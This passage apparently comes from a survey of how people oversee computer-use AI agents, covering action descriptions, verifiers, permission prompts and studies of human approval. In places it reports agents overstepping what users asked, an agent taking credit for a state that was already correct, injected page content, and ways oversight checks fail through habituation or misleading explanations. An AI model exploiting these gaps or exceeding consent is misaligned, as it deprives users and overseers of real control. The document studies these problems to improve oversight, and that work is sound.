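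H(prefix ‖ *D* ‖ H(*T* ‖ *V*))

The prefix marks the format. *D* identifies the application and usually the contract, the blockchain program that will act on the message. *T* is a fingerprint of the fields' names and types, and *V* holds their values. The contract computes a fingerprint of the whole message from the data it receives. If a dishonest page persuaded someone to sign "amount: 19" and then submitted 1,900, this fingerprint would differ from the signed one and the contract would reject the signature.

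The fields can still be hard to read, since some digital currencies store $19 as 19,000,000. ERC-7730, which the hardware-wallet maker Ledger proposed in 2024, defines files that translate such fields into text like "Send 19 USDC" (USDC is a currency pegged to the dollar). Each file lists the contracts it applies to. The signature doesn't cover the file, so a wrong or malicious file could give a dangerous transaction a harmless description. Wallets therefore have to get these files from a source they trust, such as a registry that people review.

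Computer-use agents could borrow the idea behind EIP-712 and generate the text that the overseer reads from the same data that determines the action. In Mintlify's Playwright example, the harness could discard the description that comes with the command and write the prompt from the label of the button that the reference number identifies. The overseer would then be approving the button that the agent is about to press, and the harness could refuse to click if the button changed after she approved it.

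EIP-712 ensures that the contract receives the amount the person saw, but it doesn't control what the contract then does with that amount. An expert can at least inspect the contract's code on the blockchain before anyone signs. A restaurant's server is private, so an overseer can find out what a click did only from the result.

### Recording what changed

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe a task by its results. Their system, TaskVM, keeps three sets of facts: the *desired* state that the user wants, the facts to *preserve*, and the *observed* state of the applications. A task is complete when:

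(observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserve)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". An agent that reaches the goal but disturbs something on the preserve list has failed.

Yang and colleagues give the example of postponing a project briefing by a day without touching a flight that someone has already booked. With days of the week added, it might go like this:

1. A model reads the screens and turns the visible text into variables, including the date in the calendar, the date in the team's announcement and the details of the flight.
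2. The user changes the desired date from Tuesday to Wednesday and marks the flight as something to preserve. The observed date still reads Tuesday.
3. Another call to the model, the executor, makes the change through the ordinary interface, with clicks and keystrokes.
4. A colleague asks for Thursday. The user pauses the agent and edits the desired date, which starts a new numbered "epoch". If the executor was about to act on the old date, TaskVM discards that action before it reaches the screen.
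5. The executor reports that it has finished. A separate verifier examines fresh screenshots to see whether both dates read Thursday and the flight is unchanged. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that the agent can't take credit for a date that was already right.
6. If the user wants to undo the work, TaskVM separates actions that it can reverse, such as typing a draft, from those that it can only compensate for, such as sending a notice that now needs a correction. It marks completed payments and other irreversible actions as locked.

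Step 4 checks a precondition, much as Wang and colleagues' hybrid system does just before each click. Step 5 keeps the agent from certifying its own work. In the TangleTown case, a verifier that looked at the cart would have had a good chance of noticing the error in the log.

TaskVM also takes unusual care over shared reference. Its models receive only data whose exact text a person could see on the screen, which excludes hidden identifiers and accessibility labels. Each variable links to the part of the screen it came from, so a sighted overseer can compare the two. A blind overseer may find this less helpful, since the rule excludes the labels her screen reader announces.

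In a test with 36 tasks, TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. The advantage was small, and TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, while the direct agent took about four and the planner about three.

The verifier is only partly independent of the executor. It doesn't share the executor's conversation, but in these tests both ran on the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. If that model tends to misread a small "$19" as "$10", the verifier may confirm the executor's mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out such correlated failures. A verifier that ran on another company's model, or a simple program that compares text, would probably share fewer of the executor's errors.

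Yang and colleagues also had 37 people use TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface to supervise recorded runs, which kept the agent's behaviour the same across interfaces. Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM (5.54 out of 7, compared with 4.36) and felt more able to correct it, but the study did not show that they intervened more successfully or understood the task better. With each interface, 12 of 35 scored attempts met the required standard at the point of intervention. Participants answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people provided data for a direct comparison, which showed no reliable difference.

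The method has limits. A screen that shows a new travel date doesn't prove that the airline has processed the refund. Video editing and illustration don't divide neatly into variables. The user also has to decide what belongs on the preserve list, and nobody can list everything an agent might disturb.

### What an element can do

Iqbal avoids relying on a site's words in a different way, by using the rules a browser already enforces about what each part of a page can do. A link opens another page and a form submits its fields, but a plain heading does neither, even if its text reads "Click here to confirm your order".

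Iqbal's system, INTACT, records what every page element can do under the browser's rules and who created or last changed it. Who made an element matters because many pages contain material from advertisers and other outside companies. When these companies' scripts write something into a page, browsers normally treat the result as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, this misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements.

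The agent's model then processes one element at a time, without access to the text of the others. If it proposes an action that the element doesn't support, the harness blocks it. If the element comes from a third party, INTACT requires the user's consent first. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 pages, and 73.1% got past a conventional planner, compared with 12.8% for INTACT. Those that got past INTACT reached the user only as requests for consent. Processing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

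From such a record, an overseer could learn, for instance, that a "Pay" button came from an advertiser and not the restaurant. But the record describes only the kind of effect a button has, so it can show that the button submits a form but not that the form orders a medium pizza for $19. INTACT also assumes that the site is honest, so it offers no protection against a restaurant that mislabels its own checkout.

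### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Same reference for both | Faithful | Useful level | Coverage | Overseer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plover's plans | Mostly, once the user has edited them | If the agent's account is right | Yes | Almost anything on a screen | Yes, while watching |
| Accessibility labels | Best for screen-reader users | If the developer's labels are right | Too low | Wide, with many gaps | Partly, against the visible label |
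| WebMCP tools and hints | If title and description agree | If the site is honest and careful | Yes | Sites that declare tools | Only from the result |
| TaskVM's record | Yes, for what is on the screen | Unless the verifier repeats a misreading | Yes | Programs with clear, visible values | Yes, against the screen |
| INTACT's element record | Yes, for the kind of effect | Yes, under the browser's rules | Too low | Web pages | Hardly, without technical knowledge |
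| Clear signing | Yes, for the signed values | Values yes, added labels only if the file is right | Yes | Contracts with a readable format | Yes, on a trusted device |

A WebMCP call describes an action precisely before it happens, but relies on the site to label its tools honestly. TaskVM's record doesn't need the site's labels, but it can confirm an effect only after it has happened. Because their weaknesses differ, the two are useful together, at least on sites that offer tools.

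### The pizza order in three formats

The invented restaurant again has an empty cart and a size menu already set to "medium", but this time its software also adds a $3 garlic dip to the cart with every pizza. The user has asked only for a Hawaiian pizza.

A plan in the style of Plover might look like this when the agent is ready to press the button:

- Completed: Open the restaurant's menu.
- Completed: Find the Hawaiian pizza.
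- Pending: Press "Add to cart" next to the Hawaiian pizza.

The user can see which dish the agent has chosen. If she is attentive, she may notice that the plan has no step for choosing a size, and she can add one. The plan doesn't mention the dip because the agent doesn't plan to add it.

In WebMCP, the restaurant would first declare the tool. This version follows the pattern of a booking demonstration, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*:

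```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "addToCart",
  title: "Add a dish to your cart",
  description: "Add a dish from the menu to the cart.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      dish: { type: "string" },
      size: { type: "string",
              enum: ["small", "medium", "large"] },
      quantity: { type: "integer" }
    },
    required: ["dish", "size", "quantity"]
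  },
  annotations: {
    readOnlyHint: false,
    consequentialHint: false
  },
  execute: async (input) => addDish(input)
});
```

The agent would then send this call:

```
{
  "tool": "addToCart",
  "arguments": {
    "dish": "Hawaiian pizza",
    "size": "medium",
    "quantity": 1
  }
}
```

Because the restaurant requires a size as input, the agent has to supply one, and an overseer who reads the call will see "medium" before it runs. If the size were optional, the agent could leave it out, and the call would show no more than the plan does. The call doesn't show the price because the price isn't an input. The dip is hidden inside `addDish`, which is the restaurant's own code, so the overseer sees it only if the restaurant includes it in the reply.

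In TaskVM's terms, the user would set the desired and preserved values, and the system would fill in the rest from the screen:

| Variable | Desired | Preserve | Observed before | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian pizzas in the cart | 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| Size | medium | | medium | medium |
| Other items in the cart | | none | none | garlic dip, $3 |

The observed state satisfies the desired state but violates the preserve list, so the verifier rejects the task. It would also reject the task if the kitchen had run out of pineapple, because the number of pizzas would still be 0. In that case, Plover's plan might still mark the step as completed, and the WebMCP call would look the same whether or not it had worked.

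TaskVM detects the dip only because the user wrote "none" in the third row. Without that row, one medium Hawaiian pizza in the cart would count as success. The table also doesn't show how the dip got there, so the overseer needs to see the call, which doesn't request one. If the log shows no other calls or clicks, she can conclude that the restaurant, not the agent, added the dip, and that asking the agent to try again would probably have the same result.

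## Whether action descriptions help people judge an agent

A clear description of the pizza order is of little use if the user still approves the wrong thing. Suppose the restaurant's software adds the garlic dip and she pays for it without noticing. This could happen for at least four reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What happened at the checkout prompt | Possible remedy |
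|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Nothing she saw mentioned the dip | Show her more |
| Wrong level of description | She saw only a command such as `submit(form=3)`, or only "Order dinner" | Describe the order itself |
| Poor organisation | The dip was on line 31 of a 40-line log | Put the relevant facts together |
| Habituation | The prompt listed the dip, but it was her fiftieth prompt that day and she approved it like the rest | Ask her less often |

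Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock.

Any test of these remedies has to count the good actions people refuse as well as the bad ones they approve, because a display that frightened people into refusing everything would prevent every bad approval.

### Missing information

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how approvals change as people receive more facts. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. As with the outdated budget file in an earlier example, a person can recognize the problem only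 by seeing the previous steps.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, with 20 people per display. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| Display | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
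| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. When the log replaced the plain prompt, the approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points for unsafe requests but only 4.2 points for legitimate ones. An approval also became better evidence that the action was safe, because people approved legitimate requests 2.7 times as often as unsafe ones with the log, compared with 1.7 times with the plain prompt.

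The plain prompt, which did not repeat the user's restriction, might do better in ordinary use. The volunteers were judging someone else's request, whereas a user who had written "summary totals only" herself might remember it.

An overseer can also lack information about things the agent passed over. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the customer's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight other tasks by watching recordings. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Participants could signal approval by letting the recording continue, or disagreement by skipping it.

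People overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. But Operator deserves much of the credit. When Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask about the other five. Results on those five depended more on the person, and they were mixed:

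| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from about half of the 22 participants, so one person can move it by around ten points.

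Overseers also noticed fewer manipulative designs, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They avoided many of the designs because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Tang and colleagues call the narrowing of attention to the agent's chosen path "attentional tunneling". One participant said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones."

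Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess the agent's reasons because the display showed its actions without explaining them. One assumed the agent had picked the cheapest product. A sentence giving the reason would have helped these participants, but it would not have shown them the other products.

A log of actions has the same gap. In the first of three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran on Magentic-UI, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks, including the pizza order and listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts at the tuna task were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled to the appetiser section. A log has no entry for a scroll that never happened, so a person can check every line and still miss the error.

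### The wrong level of description

Some approval prompts contain the right facts in a form that few people can use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, analyses 290 reports. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often a better description would have changed the decision.

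Descriptions can also be too general. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in their second study, again with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. Participants judged finished answers to questions that required several pages of research. They had three new displays, all with annotated screenshots, and could open the original trace beside them:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in sequence.
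- *Citation* gave a short written answer with links to the evidence for each part.
- *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and the assumptions the agent had made where the request left something open.

People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with Flowchart, 52% with Citation and 65% with Specification. The ranking may partly reflect differences in the questions, because each display had its own set of three questions.

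The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart that runs from "open menu" to "find pizza" to "add to cart" looks equally reasonable whether the agent added a Hawaiian or a pepperoni, because the method is right in both cases and the flowchart doesn't show which pizza the agent chose.

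Because Specification left out the process, participants found it hard to connect to what the agent had done and took longer to answer, averaging 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. They opened the original trace eight times while using Specification, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. The original trace came first on average when eight participants ranked the displays by how well each supported checking, but last when all 12 ranked them by preference.

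Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In one example about museum memberships, the agent had assumed that the family would bring no guests. Under the earlier definition, a list of assumptions shows the overseer which choices the agent treated as permitted, so she can decide whether she would accept them too.

### The same facts, better organised

The original Magentic-UI trace is very detailed, and nine of the 12 people in the first study criticised it as verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

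In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Green ticks marked requirements the agent had met, question marks those it could not confirm, and red crosses those the evidence contradicted. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

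| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By the study's cutoffs, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The time saving looks useful, but its interval includes zero and it was measured only on errors that people found. Across all answers, the new display saved 12 seconds.

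The reported averages imply that people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the original trace. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors overall. The gain came from the right answers, of which people accepted all 24 with the new display and 22 with the original trace.

The new display also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. With the original trace, participants who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05). With the new display, their confidence was 4.82 when the answer was wrong and 4.71 when it was right. An overseer who rechecks only the answers she feels unsure about would therefore have less reason to recheck the wrong ones.

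The green ticks may be partly responsible. The display made the agent's claims easier to read, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some differences between the displays.

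The Cumulative Consent Ledger, the last display in the invoice study, takes its facts from a different source. A recorder outside the agent stores each tool call with its details and effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. Hossain and colleagues built the display on four principles:

- Restate the intent, by quoting the user's original restriction word for word.
- Bind the review to the exact action, by showing the tool, file and recipient that will be used and checking again if they change after the review.
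- Compose the consequence, by stating the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps.
- Keep every claim checkable, by linking it to the recorded events and showing gaps in the evidence as gaps.

The third principle leads to a description of the combined effect of an action and the steps before it, which we can call a consequence statement. In the invoice example, the user would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this as forbidden, but she can see her own restriction on the same screen and decide.

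To write such a statement, the system has to know where each file came from. It keeps a lineage record, in which a new file inherits the ancestors of everything the agent read to make it:

*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*)

Here *L* is the set of a file's recorded sources, ∪ combines sets, and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent reads the invoices and a list of suppliers before writing "report.csv", the record names both as sources, even if the agent copied from only one. This rule is cautious so that a sensitive source is never left out unnoticed.

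In the invoice case, ancestry alone doesn't show whether the agent broke the user's restriction, because a file of summary totals also comes from the raw rows. The system checks how the agent derived the file against the restriction, then classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. In a separate test on 120 actions that broke a restriction, it identified 107, missed seven and classed six as unknown. It also raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. The lineage links helped most with violations that depended on earlier steps. The system found 69 of these 80 violations with the links and 48 without them.

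Volunteers using the ledger had the same facts as those using the chronological log, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the facts were organised. There were 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the log and 29 out of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of requests and variation between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better organisation probably helped, but the results are also compatible with no effect.

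Understanding also improved slightly, from 76.7% to 81.7% of questions answered correctly, but the interval again includes zero. The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

People's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log, whereas the ticks in the Magentic-UI study made the match worse. However, the statements in the ledger were correct, while some of the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people catch deliberately wrong statements, since their results so far apply only to accurate ones.

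Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which is far more than most users would see. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, those using the ledger would stop about eight of the 10 unsafe requests and needlessly refuse about 140 of the 990 safe ones. Real users would not tolerate that for long. They would probably start approving more requests, including some of the unsafe ones.

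### Habituation

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. People may have stopped reading the prompts, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

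Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

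The automated check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people refused, and another 800 that people had approved. Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the check alone would have stopped, so people like these testers would have added very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests habituation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Habituation within the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about files that weren't theirs.

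Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they still read some of what it asks them. They may be less habituated to plans because plans are rarer than permission prompts. But plans also describe the work at a level of detail that people have opinions about, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review code changes written by agents approved more of them over time. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes and by 3.8 among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose rates changed by at least five points in either direction, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The overall rise could reflect habituation, or reviewers could have correctly learned to trust the agents. An analysis of the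 effort reviewers put into comments supports habituation, though someone with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

Software practitioners report the same decline in themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About a third of the 107 (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while about a third said they skimmed them and one in five said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all started to look alike.

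In the same survey, however, 76.6% reported taking more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% over unexpected requests. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible if people can recognise those requests at a glance. But in the Anthropic experiment, most testers approved prompts that contained clearly dangerous commands.

The study also warns developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A user who has approved 20 similar requests may want the agent to stop asking, or she may have approved them because she was hurried or tired. Software that learned from her clicks would turn those approvals into a rule in either case.

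### Asking less often

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this approach with two others in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

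One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when a prompt asked about one |
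|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules were the least protected against unrequested actions. After adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved everything. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the automated group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

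The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt and rules allowed the other 15. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required. Their choice was reasonable because they could not have known this when they set the rule.

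The group with rules saw far fewer prompts than the group that had to approve each action, but approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. This doesn't fit a simple account of habituation, in which each additional prompt makes approval more likely. Part of the reason for the larger share is that people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But if we count every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already taken precautions. The experiment can't show whether they felt this way, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show what months of prompts would do.

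Every group saw the same plain-language account of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so the wrong level of description is not a good explanation either. Some of the approvals may have been genuine. All 31 people in the rules group who were prompted about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, which many travellers would welcome. By the earlier definition, an action that the overseer accepts with full knowledge is not a misunderstanding, even if she never asked for it.

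Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want an agent to do. The rules group was later asked to approve 56 actions that the same person had wanted the agent never to take, and they approved 24 of them. Their answers evidently depended on whether they were considering an action in general or responding to a request from a waiting agent. Participants in all three groups also reported similarly high levels of control, so they did not notice the weaker protection.

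The other solution is to hand most approvals to software. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The model behind the check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because they can mislead the model into a bad decision, as they can mislead a person. When the developers included both the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check did worse on a test of cases in which Claude had gone too far.

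In tests for the earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, asking Claude to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic does not consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes work.

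A user can settle that kind of question in a few seconds if it comes in a form she understands and she hasn't already answered it many times. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which software blocks clear violations and a person decides cases where the record is incomplete. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so it is unknown whether people would keep reading consequence statements after months of use.

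## Whether requiring legible actions limits what agents can do

Suppose a user asks her agent to order twelve different pizzas for an office party. The agent could do this in a few seconds with one script, or work through the menu click by click while she watches. She can't read code, so she could follow only the clicks. If a rule requires the agent to act in ways she can follow, it has to give up the script, and perhaps some speed and accuracy too. The worry is that this loss is large and will grow as agents improve.

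### What a rule could demand

A rule could require an agent's reasoning, actions or outcomes to be legible. Legible reasoning would let the user follow why the agent chose this restaurant, legible actions would let her follow each step towards the cart, and legible outcomes would let her know that the cart holds twelve pizzas and costs $228. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. It could run a script that she can't read and still report the cart correctly, or it could make clicks that she can follow without understanding the agent's reasons for them.

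Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for the first two in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Their companion report on AI agents defines legibility, the ninth of its ten principles, as "the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making process" in terms accessible to users, operators and other people it affects. That process includes planning, tool choice and intermediate reasoning steps. A separate principle, auditability, covers whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A log of 400 coordinate clicks might be auditable, but it would not be legible because hardly anyone could understand it.

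The practical guidance, which is milder than the definition, is for developers to build displays that explain plans, tools and reasoning, and for the organisations that deploy an agent to decide which consequential decisions it should flag as they happen. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, but it is a non-binding set of research priorities.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is law but doesn't apply yet, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while the systems are in use. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to monitor, override and stop the system, and "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". The article doesn't require readable reasoning or any particular form of action, and the oversight measures it requires depend on the system's risks and autonomy.

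An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applications would probably be subject to the rules from the first date, while one that orders pizza would almost certainly not be subject to them at all.

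### The argument from restriction

The case against such rules has a simple core:

1. A legibility requirement rules out some of the ways in which an agent could act.
2. The best of the remaining ways can't be better than the best of all the ways.
3. On many important tasks, the best ways are ones that people can't follow, and this becomes more common as agents improve.
4. So the requirement costs a good deal of performance, and the cost will grow.

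Let *B* be all the ways an agent could carry out a task, *L* the ones a given overseer can follow, and *V(b)* the value of acting in way *b*. Since *L* is part of *B*:

max of *V(b)* over *L* ≤ max of *V(b)* over *B*

The inequality makes the first two premises hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that requiring legible actions makes the agent do any worse. The two sides are equal whenever one of the best ways to do the task is legible. If three routes to the cart are equally good and the user can follow only one, the agent loses nothing by taking that one.

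The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is empirical. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a program for sorting lists, suggesting that a very capable AI might write extremely efficient code that people find hard to understand, because nothing in its training rewarded clarity.

The inequality also compares the best behaviour available in each set, which real agents seldom find. An agent with fewer options may do better in practice because it has fewer ways to go wrong.

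Finally, a user cares about her agent's mistakes as well as how many tasks it completes. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 orders. Each correct order is worth $5 to her, and each wrong order she doesn't catch costs her $40. Orders she stops or the agent never finishes are worth nothing.

net value = $5 × correct orders − $40 × wrong orders × (1 − share of wrong orders caught)

| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Wrong orders caught | Net value |
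|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in any form | 920 | 80 | 0 | 25% | $2,200 |
| Legible, slightly less capable | 900 | 100 | 0 | 70% | $3,300 |
| Legible, much less capable | 700 | 100 | 200 | 70% | $2,300 |
| Legible, but the overseer catches no more | 900 | 100 | 0 | 25% | $1,500 |

The second agent makes more mistakes than the first but is worth one and a half times as much, because only 30 of its wrong orders get through, compared with 60 of the first agent's. Even the third agent is worth slightly more than the first. But if an uncaught error cost less than about $3.30, the first agent would be worth more than the second.

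The last row, where the legible agent is the worst choice, is realistic. For example, the reorganised Magentic-UI trace did not help people catch more wrong answers. The table also leaves out reading time. In the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, a decision took about 17 seconds longer with the consent ledger than with a plain prompt, which would add almost five hours over 1,000 orders.

The inequality still holds, because it applies to any measure of value, including this one. If developers selected unrestricted agents for their net value, those agents would act legibly whenever doing so increased that value, and no rule would be necessary. A rule can help because developers mostly train and compare agents by the tasks they complete, without measuring whether anyone could have caught the mistakes.

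### Clicks, scripts and programming interfaces

OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write code instead of returning clicks and keystrokes. This seems to support the third premise, since the model's own developer prefers the form that fewer users can read. But OpenAI's current guide gives no success rates for either form, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

According to OpenAI's earlier guide, for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, code is often better suited to tasks that involve loops, conditions or inspecting the page structure, and it can save time and computing costs on longer tasks. OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-5.4 to work through code, so some of the advantage may come from that training rather than from code itself.

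It is also unclear that code is less legible. For the office party, the central part of the script might look like this:

```
for (const { dish, size } of orders) {
  const item = page.getByRole('listitem')
                   .filter({ hasText: dish });
  await item.getByLabel('Size').selectOption(size);
  await item.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to cart' }).click();
}
```

A programmer can see in a few seconds that the script sets a size for every pizza. With a live view, she would have to watch the agent order all twelve to confirm this. Reading the script, she might also notice that the filter mistakenly accepts any menu item that contains the dish's name, so if the menu no longer has the ordinary Hawaiian but still has a "Vegan Hawaiian", the script will order the vegan one. Someone who can't read code would learn neither of these things from the script, but she might notice the word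 "Vegan" if she watched the agent click.

A script is more legible than clicks to a programmer and less legible to a non-programmer. Even the programmer learns different things from each, because the script shows what the agent will do in every case it provides for, while the clicks show what happened in the one case that arose. Kirchner and colleagues note that researchers have measured the legibility of code by whether people can trace what it does, find its bugs or summarise its purpose. A good summary could help the non-programmer understand the script's purpose, but she would still depend on someone else to trace what it does and find its bugs.

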